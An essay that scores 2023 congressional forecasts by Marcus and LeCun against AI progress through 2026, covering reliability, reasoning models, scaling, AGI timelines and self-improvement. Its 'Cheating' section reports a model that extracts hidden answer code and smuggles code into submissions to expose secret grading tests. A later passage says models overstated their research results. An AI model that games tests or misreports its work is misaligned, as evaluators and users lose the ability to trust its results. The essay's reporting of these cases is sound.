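Most benchmarks give a model one try at each question, and some count a success if any of several tries is right. For a stricter test, Kelly and colleagues arranged 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants, such as the same puzzle with different names. They ran every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each question in a group four times.

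The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on one try but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure. The last column below shows what the compounding formula predicts from the single-try score.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

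The formula greatly underestimates reliability here because failures cluster on particular questions. A model that gets a question right once will usually get it right again. But small gaps between models still widen over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries must be right.

If a model lacked an ability, it should fail most of the variants in a group of questions that needs it. Among the twelve best models, in 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any failure, the failures were confined to one of the four variants. The chance of getting a whole group right was only 2 to 8 points higher than if results on the four variants were unrelated. Seeing a model solve one puzzle therefore helps surprisingly little in predicting whether it will solve a similar one.

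These questions overstate how often models fail at easy things. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong. Misreading an image caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Individual volunteers working without tools got 90.8 percent of the final original questions right, slightly below the single-try score of each of the twelve best models. Nobody gave the same person a question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

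*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on agents. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks, all without known errors. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, and asked the agents how confident they were.

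Over those two years reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents handled tool timeouts well, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request. Newer models were better at matching their confidence to their results and broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The finding depends on an unusual definition. Rabanser and colleagues wanted reliability to be independent of accuracy, so they scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as

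(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails five times out of five. One success in five and four successes in five both score 0.36. A model could go from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time without any gain on this measure. That is useful for an engineer who wants predictable behavior. A customer who wants the right refund would notice a large improvement.

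### Cheating

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use to grade it. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. METR believes that test prompts influence how often a model cheats, so the rate could differ in ordinary use.

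Cheating complicates both verdicts. When testers miss it, a model looks more capable than it is, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand. It is also a kind of unreliability that success rates can't measure, because the user receives something that appears to work.

### Were they still unreliable?

Models were still unreliable at the end of 2025. METR doesn't publish horizons for 90 percent success, because it has too few tasks to measure them well, but its curve allows a rough estimate. If the 80 percent horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50 percent one, the 90 percent horizon is about 9 to 17 times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, that is roughly 20 to 35 minutes, well short of an hour, and it would be less on messier work. If Marcus's "inherent unreliability" is read as an unhedged forecast that the weakness would last, it has a Brier score of 0.02 or better. He gets modest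 credit for it, since few people in 2023 expected agents to work unsupervised within three years.

The word "inherent" is less well supported than the rest of the phrase. The length of task that agents could finish 80 percent of the time had been doubling about as fast as the length they could finish 50 percent of the time, which would be odd if the method itself fixed the amount of error.

By December 2026, whether Marcus's claim holds depends on the kind of work. By the same calculation, a model with a 16-hour horizon has about a 90 percent chance of completing tidy programming tasks of one to two hours, so the best models may no longer count as unreliable on such tasks. For work without an automatic check, the results from Epoch AI and from inside OpenAI and Google still support his claim.

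## Checking the claim that language models would plateau or could not reason

In September 2023 LeCun told the Senate Intelligence Committee that current language models were "not capable of reasoning." No witness forecast a plateau that directly, and the closest thing to such a forecast is in the essay Marcus linked to. The strong version of the plateau claim is that language models will stop improving. The weak version is that larger training runs will no longer be enough on their own, so developers will need new methods to get much further.

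By the end of 2025 the strong claim was false, though the weak one was mostly true. The claim that language models cannot reason was also false, if reasoning includes solving new problems that take many steps of inference. LeCun's examples from the physical world held up better. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several US cities, but nobody could buy a robot that reliably cleared the table and filled the dishwasher by itself.

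A reasonable test of the strong claim is whether the best model of late 2025 could correctly answer at least half of the questions that GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, got wrong. Using GPT-4o as the baseline slightly favors the skeptics, since GPT-4 is a year older. The test for reasoning is whether a model could solve at least half of a set of hard problems written after its training.

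### What o1 added

Until 2024, developers improved language models mostly by scaling, which means training bigger networks on more text with more computation. The case for scaling drew on a 2020 OpenAI paper about a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss followed a power law, roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computation in training. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Diminishing returns were therefore part of the law from the start. People disagreed about whether small improvements in prediction would go on producing large improvements in ability.

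OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, relied on more than scaling. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI did not publish the details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. The developer collects problems with answers that a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass certain tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its intermediate steps. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of steps that led to right answers.

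In a simplified version of the method, suppose the model gets 4 of 16 attempts at a problem right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. Training adjusts the model in proportion to those scores. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works best on problems the model already solves occasionally, and it needs a reliable way to check the answers. Mathematics and programming have many such problems and many reliable ways to check answers.

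The second change was to spend more computation on each answer. OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high school students. The model got 74 percent right with one attempt per question, 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also tested a version with extra training in programming on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the usual 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. It scored 362, enough for a gold medal, when allowed 10,000 submissions.

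These gains require a lot of computation. In OpenAI's charts, accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of computation, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation again. With reasoning models, developers have a second thing to scale, but it also has diminishing returns.

### Scores on fixed tests

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine. GPQA Diamond is the subset of its best-checked questions. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Its designer, François Chollet, wanted a test that memory would not help with.

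| Test | GPT-4o | Early reasoning models | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% (o1) | 92.4% |
| AIME | 9.3% (2024 exam) | 74.4% (o1, 2024 exam) | 100% (2025 exam) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 76% (preview of o3) | 86% |

GPT-4 scored 39 percent on the full GPQA set in 2023, when random guessing would have given 25 percent. On both GPQA and ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 closed about 85 percent of the gap between GPT-4o's score and a perfect score, so the strong plateau claim fails by a wide margin. The results do not fit a plateau that began in 2025 either. The best language models solved only a few percent of a harder version of ARC-AGI when it was released in March 2025, and GPT-5.2 solved 53 percent of it in December.

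The AIME row is the weakest evidence, because a model may have seen the questions in training. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although people did better. This suggests some of the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data. The 2025 exam had been public for ten months when GPT-5.2 came out, so its perfect score may also partly reflect memorization.

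### The puzzles that reasoning models failed

The best-known evidence against reasoning in language models comes from the same paper. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple chose four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. That takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The other three puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

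The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, compared DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary one, and also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, though most were well short of their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, which was surprising because following an algorithm should be easier than devising one.

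*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, raised several objections. The most damaging was that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. This was a mistake, but it explains little of the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, when a solution takes only 11 moves, and it broke a rule as early as its fourth move.

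Lawsen also thought the models ran out of space, or stopped early to avoid running out. One wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a full solution with 12 disks. Most models collapsed by 9 disks, where a solution takes only about 5,000 tokens, so the limit itself was not the cause. Lawsen accepted this after correcting an earlier draft, and argued that the models ended their answers early rather than being cut off. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, to avoid the disputed puzzles, and also concluded that space was not the main constraint.

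When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small. This shows that the models could produce the correct method, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is in many textbooks and a model could have reproduced it from memory.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiments with changes and found that both sides were partly right. Once the researchers used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, models could solve it with more than 100 pairs. They still did much worse on the Tower of Hanoi.

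The Apple result still holds mostly as a finding about reliability. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right has only a 36 percent chance of completing the 1,023 moves for 10 disks, and few people could do it in their heads. The early errors on the small river puzzle are harder to excuse. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that examples of it are scarce on the web, which would mean that the models relied on solutions in their training data. They also acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning.

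### Problems that nobody had solved before

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants six new problems each year and requires full proofs, so it comes close to the standard set above. In July 2025, a month after the Apple paper, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved the first five of the six problems. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for a gold medal. The models worked within the contestants' time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medalists to mark its own.

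If the standard for reasoning is solving half of a set of new problems, language models could reason by the end of 2025, at least in mathematics. LeCun's spoken claim does badly as an unhedged forecast, with a Brier score between 0.72 and 0.98. It was only somewhat too strong as a description of 2023, when models could solve some multi-step school problems. His written phrase, "limited abilities to reason," was accurate.

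The evidence from 2026 is far stronger. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version. The revision makes the two figures slightly less comparable, but it can't account for a difference of that size.

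In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems that almost everyone believes are intractable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version that proof-checking software can verify.

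Someone who thinks language models only retrieve what they have read can attribute a high exam score to leaked questions, but cannot explain a proof that no one had written that way. They could still argue that the models do not really reason because of how they are built, but no result could count against that claim, so it is not a forecast.

### Did pure scaling fail?

Marcus's case is strongest on the weak plateau claim. In his February Fortune column, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. He quoted his March 2022 article, "Deep learning is hitting a wall," in which he had objected that predicting words better is not the same as understanding, and that scaling laws are observations, like the trend in computer chips, and might not hold forever. Altman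 and LeCun publicly mocked him for it, with LeCun joking that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either.

By late 2024 some people who had benefited from scaling sounded more like Marcus. Marcus cites Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as repeating the point that scaling laws are not physical laws. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* calls Sutskever perhaps the most influential proponent of scaling.

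Eight days after Marcus's column, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet. The model did not have o1's reasoning training, so its release was close to an experiment in scale alone.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 (bigger) | o1 (reasoning training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 71.4% | 77.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 74.4% |

Size alone closed about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on the science questions, but only about two-fifths in mathematics. Scaling therefore still produced better models in 2025, but the improvement was poor value for the price. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5 as for text sent to GPT-4o, and withdrew developers' access to GPT-4.5 within months. No leading developer has since relied on size alone, so the weak claim was mostly true at the end of 2025 and still is.

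Marcus has not always kept to the weak claim. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) recalled warning that adding data and parameters "would eventually run out." He wrote of "a point of diminishing returns" in *LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*, and declared that "scaling has run out" in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason*. Diminishing returns are compatible with steady progress, and the 2020 power law already implied them, but if scaling had run out, GPT-4.5 should have been no better than GPT-4o.

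### Whose prediction came true?

Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he judges that his 2022 article correctly predicted that progress in pure language models would slow and that such hybrids would be needed, though he admits it did not foresee how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research might work. He counts a model that writes and runs code to check its work as such a hybrid.

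His critics answer that a reasoning model is still a language model. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes such models as "fundamentally based on LLMs," with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. This is right about how they work, since o1 produces one token after another, as GPT-4 does. LeCun had told Warner that future systems would not do that.

One finding in the Apple paper supports the critics. On MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when both could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Given enough attempts, a model that is right only occasionally does well on this measure. Reasoning training may therefore work partly by bringing out abilities the model already had from pretraining. It probably does more than that,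 because the reasoning models kept a clear lead on the AIME.

The mathematical olympiads offer a cleaner comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind earned a silver-medal score with the kind of hybrid Marcus wanted, which paired neural networks with formal proof software. People first translated the problems into a formal language. The gold-medal models of 2025 read the problems in English and, according to the companies, wrote their proofs without such software. Hybrids were therefore useful but not necessary for this kind of reasoning.

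Marcus correctly predicted that developers would have to look beyond scale. In the essay he linked to for the senators, he expected the field to turn to combining language models with other techniques "within a decade, maybe much less," and the turn toward reasoning training came in less than two years. He was much less accurate about what developers would find. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* he called for neurosymbolic AI, models of how the world works, and an understanding of cause and effect, but the biggest change was more training of the same kind of network with a different reward. This doesn't affect his score for what he told Congress, because he made the forecast in the essay.

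His doubts about the new method have held up only in part. He observed in Fortune that companies were demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where they could generate endless verified examples, and thought it unlikely to work as well in the open-ended world. OpenAI's own data partly supported him. People comparing anonymous answers strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. METR's results for agents show that the gap between checkable and uncheckable work remained in late 2026. But he also described the leading companies' results as "mild improvements," which is hard to reconcile with the models' performance in mathematics over the next two years.

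### Reasoning about harm

Marcus made a narrower claim to the senators about reasoning, and reasoning models are directly relevant to it. He told Hirono that nobody knew how to build a system that understands harm, and later wrote that generative AI was "not a good substrate" for reasoning about human values.

OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. It then tested an early version on harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

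| Share of answers that met OpenAI's standard | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest harmful requests | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 91.0% | 93.0% |

The last row matters because a model could do well on the other two by refusing almost everything. The early version of o1 refused more harmful requests and slightly fewer harmless ones, so it was better at telling them apart.

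Generative AI was thus a better substrate than Marcus thought, at least for applying written rules to new cases. These tests cannot show whether o1 understands harm, and it still gave an unacceptable answer to about one in 15 of the hardest requests. Marcus's remark to Hirono was a fair description of AI in 2023. His remark about the substrate is too vague to score, because "good" could mean better than before or safe enough for a teenager to use unsupervised.

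### Driverless taxis

Taken literally, LeCun's remark to Cornyn that "we don't have self-driving cars" was false when he made it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been selling driverless rides around Phoenix since 2020. In August 2023, less than six weeks before the hearing, California regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

LeCun evidently had a stricter standard in mind. In a later interview, quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he asked why there were no "level five" cars, which could drive anywhere and in any conditions that a person could. He also pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. No car met either standard in 2023 or at the end of 2025. Waymo's cars operate only in areas the company has prepared for, and they were trained on millions of miles of driving,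 while a teenager averaging 30 miles an hour would cover 600 miles in 20 hours.

But the senators did not hear about level five, and an ordinary listener would have concluded that driverless cars did not exist. That impression became steadily more wrong, despite a serious setback. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. California suspended the company's permit, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the taxi business. Waymo kept growing, with about 14 million rides in 2025 across Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it added more cities in 2026.

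The claim is therefore false as spoken and true as LeCun probably meant it, so it stays unscored.

### Household robots

LeCun's other example was better chosen: there were no domestic robots that could clear the table and fill the dishwasher.

At the end of 2025, that was still true outside demonstrations. The robot company Figure had released a video of its humanoid loading a dishwasher without human control. Another company, 1X, began taking orders in October for a $20,000 household humanoid called Neo. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled it remotely, and it took five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher. A developer's video shows that a robot can do a task at least once in a kitchen the developer chose, but not how it would perform in someone else's kitchen.

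This verdict may become outdated sooner than the one on cars, because 1X planned to deliver its first robots in 2026. To overturn it, a robot would have to clear tables and fill dishwashers in ordinary homes, day after day, without a remote operator.

The contrast with mathematics partly supports LeCun. In May 2023 he told an audience at Northeastern University that "text is easy" compared with driving a car, according to Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* His view fits well with the fact that a model could win a gold medal in mathematics before any robot could wash dishes unsupervised. But he had also taken the difficulty of the physical world as a sign that language models were far from reasoning, and they learned to reason about mathematics without overcoming that difficulty.

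## Checking the claim that human-level AI and its dangers were far off

Marcus told Blumenthal that AGI might take fifty years, and LeCun imagined human-level AI "a decade or two from now." AGI had not arrived by December 2026, so the witnesses were right that it was not close in 2023. It is too early to judge either forecast, since LeCun's range begins in 2033 and Marcus's fifty years end in 2073.

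Many people who follow AI closely now expect human-level systems much sooner, so both forecasts look too distant, especially Marcus's. Marcus also said in May 2023 that long-term risk was not "where we are right now." That was true then, but by late 2026, AI agents had broken into real computer systems without anyone intending it.

Marcus expected AGI to replace a large fraction of human jobs, so its arrival should be visible in the economy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effects on GDP or employment as of October 2026, even though AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

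### What two and a half years can settle

On the simplest reading, Marcus's estimate of fifty years implies a 3.6 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2025. Nearly everybody else also thought it unlikely, so its absence counts only against people who expected it almost at once, such as Elon Musk. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year." Marcus offered to bet against him, and an investor raised the stake, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. If "probably" means 55 to 80 percent, Musk's forecast has a Brier score between 0.30 and 0.64, compared with 0.001 for Marcus's (lower is better). But this result doesn't show whether 2073 is a better guess than 2030 for the arrival of AGI.

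Until the outcome is known, a scorer can compare the forecast with later estimates, including the witness's own. A witness who says fifty years in 2023 and ten years in 2026 has more or less conceded that the first figure was too high. Later estimates are weaker evidence than the outcome because they can also be wrong, and forecasters tend to be wrong together when they are all reacting to the same new models. The scorer should therefore label any such score as interim and discard it once the outcome is known.

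### How the estimates moved

In October 2023, a month after LeCun testified, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some about "high-level machine intelligence," meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor," meaning that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

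| Event | Even chance by, 2022 survey | Even chance by, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 |

The dates for 2023 and the size of each change come from VentureBeat. The first estimate moved 13 years closer in 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The gap between the rows is more surprising. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet researchers put the two events 69 years apart. Marcus's 2073 falls between them, so his forecast was not unusual among researchers in 2023, though it was much later than their estimate for machines that could do every task. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives another reason for caution. Each respondent provides only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to use judgment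 in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

Users of forecasting platforms already expected human-level AI sooner than the researchers did. On Metaculus, where members of the public forecast events and can see how accurate they have been, the median forecast for the best-known AGI question was in the early 2030s in mid-2023 and still was at the end of 2025. That question requires a robot to assemble a model car, so an AI that could only do office work would not qualify.

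Not everyone who expected AGI soon became more confident during 2025. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments that agents might, by August, complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours. GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks that take a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

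In 2026, most of the surprises were that AI progressed faster than forecast. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. According to Todd, most members of a forecasting panel also expected agents to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and agents reached that level in April.

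An error of decades is a good reason to distrust other long forecasts by the same people. But their AGI dates may not be wrong by as much, because mathematics is unusually easy to check and to train AI on.

### What Legg and Hassabis expect

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given one of the shortest recent estimates. In November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional figure of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In an earlier interview, when his figure for minimal AGI was 50 percent, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's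 *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, down from his previous estimate of three to five (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He has proposed an "Einstein test," in which a model that knows only the physics of 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. His standard sounds closer to Legg's full AGI than to the minimal kind, so Hassabis is probably the more optimistic of the two.

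Both men have a commercial interest in short timelines, because their employer sells AI and spends enormous sums on data centers, and that spending is easier to justify if AGI is near. They also see models that outsiders can't. Commercial interest is a fairly weak explanation for Legg's forecast, because he named 2028 on a personal blog in 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind.

Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. If Hassabis's forecast slipped by the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Nobody has tested whether this pattern holds for forecasts of several years.

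### An interim score

A scorer can reuse the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the witness's probability and q is a later estimate.

On the constant-chance reading, Marcus's fifty years give AGI a 6.2 percent chance by the end of 2027. Suppose that Legg's 65 percent were right for the event Marcus meant. Then the expected score is

(0.062 − 0.65)² + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

Someone who had said 65 percent all along would still expect a score of 0.23, because the less likely outcome sometimes happens even when the probability is right. The other 0.35 or so comes from disagreeing with Legg.

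The result depends heavily on whose estimate the scorer uses. The table also includes LeCun's estimate of a decade or two, which implies about an 18 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2027 if it means a median of fifteen years. The estimate in the 2023 survey was a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. The 17 percent figure comes from a Metaculus question about a bet on a demanding set of tasks.

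| Later estimate | Chance by the end of 2027 | Marcus's expected score | LeCun's expected score | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Metaculus users, January 2025 | 17% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Legg, November 2026 | 65% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Both witnesses did about as well as anyone could if we go by the first two estimates, but badly if we go by Legg's, with Marcus the worse of the two. Legg had three and a half more years of evidence, so his estimate can't show that the witnesses were unreasonable in 2023.

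It may also describe the wrong event. An agent that does what most people can do at a desk would not necessarily replace a large fraction of jobs, because many jobs are physical. If Marcus's AGI is closer to Legg's full AGI, 6 percent by the end of 2027 might be about right, since even Legg expects full AGI in the early 2030s. A median of 2073 would still be hard to defend.

### What the witnesses said later

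LeCun has shortened his estimate somewhat. In October 2024 he wrote on social media that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and could take much longer. This estimate overlaps with the early end of the one he gave the senators. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds the kind of system he had recommended to them, so he too now has a commercial interest in his view of AI.

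Marcus's later views are easiest to find in his bets. In June 2022, before he testified, he had already challenged Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029, in Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

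1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert.
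7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

The last four tasks are meant to test the limits of the most capable people, and AI must do the writing and the science with little or no human help. A panel of judges will decide the outcome and will allow roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The two men did not include any robotics tasks.

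If Marcus loses the bet, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Marcus if he thinks his chance of losing is below 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. His acceptance is therefore almost no evidence of what he expects, and the announcement warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Brundage would have to be at least 91 percent confident of winning for the bet to be worthwhile to him. Early in 2025, Metaculus users gave him only a 17 percent chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

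Brundage's bet is still open, and it is much closer than it looked when he made it. He needs AI to master eight of the ten tasks, so he would lose if it mastered only the first six, even though such a system would arguably be Legg's minimal AGI. The mathematical results of 2026 make the tenth task look feasible, and perhaps the ninth, if the judges accept mathematics as a science. With both, Brundage might win even if AI can't write a great screenplay, but only if it has also mastered all of the first six tasks, including writing bug-free code and legal briefs with no invented cases.

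### Self-improvement in two years or in twenty

Marcus told Blumenthal that a lot more self-improvement "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years." The remark has no Brier score, but it is still worth asking which end of his range was closer.

The two years ended on May 16, 2025. Two days earlier, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that achieved a small degree of self-improvement by finding a way to cut the training time of Google's own Gemini models by 1 percent. By January 2026, leading companies were using their systems to speed up research, with each generation helping to build the next, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Experts at a CSET workshop in July 2025 had disagreed about how far this could go.

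The automation of AI development went much further in 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), from the Chinese technology blog 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern." Its next goal is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR has tried to measure the effect at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

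Epoch AI found much less when it tested whether models could invent a research method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to devise something as good. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. The experiment covered only one method, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI research in general.

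The two sets of results are compatible, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose programming takes half the time in a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant programming would only double the speed. A company could therefore let AI write nearly all its code and still depend on people to decide what is worth trying.

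Researchers reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a stronger process, in which each improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. The startup Weco came closer to demonstrating this in July 2026, when its agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and produced a version that beat one engineers had tuned for two years. But people still chose the goal, the tests and the budget, and some of the apparent speed gains were false.

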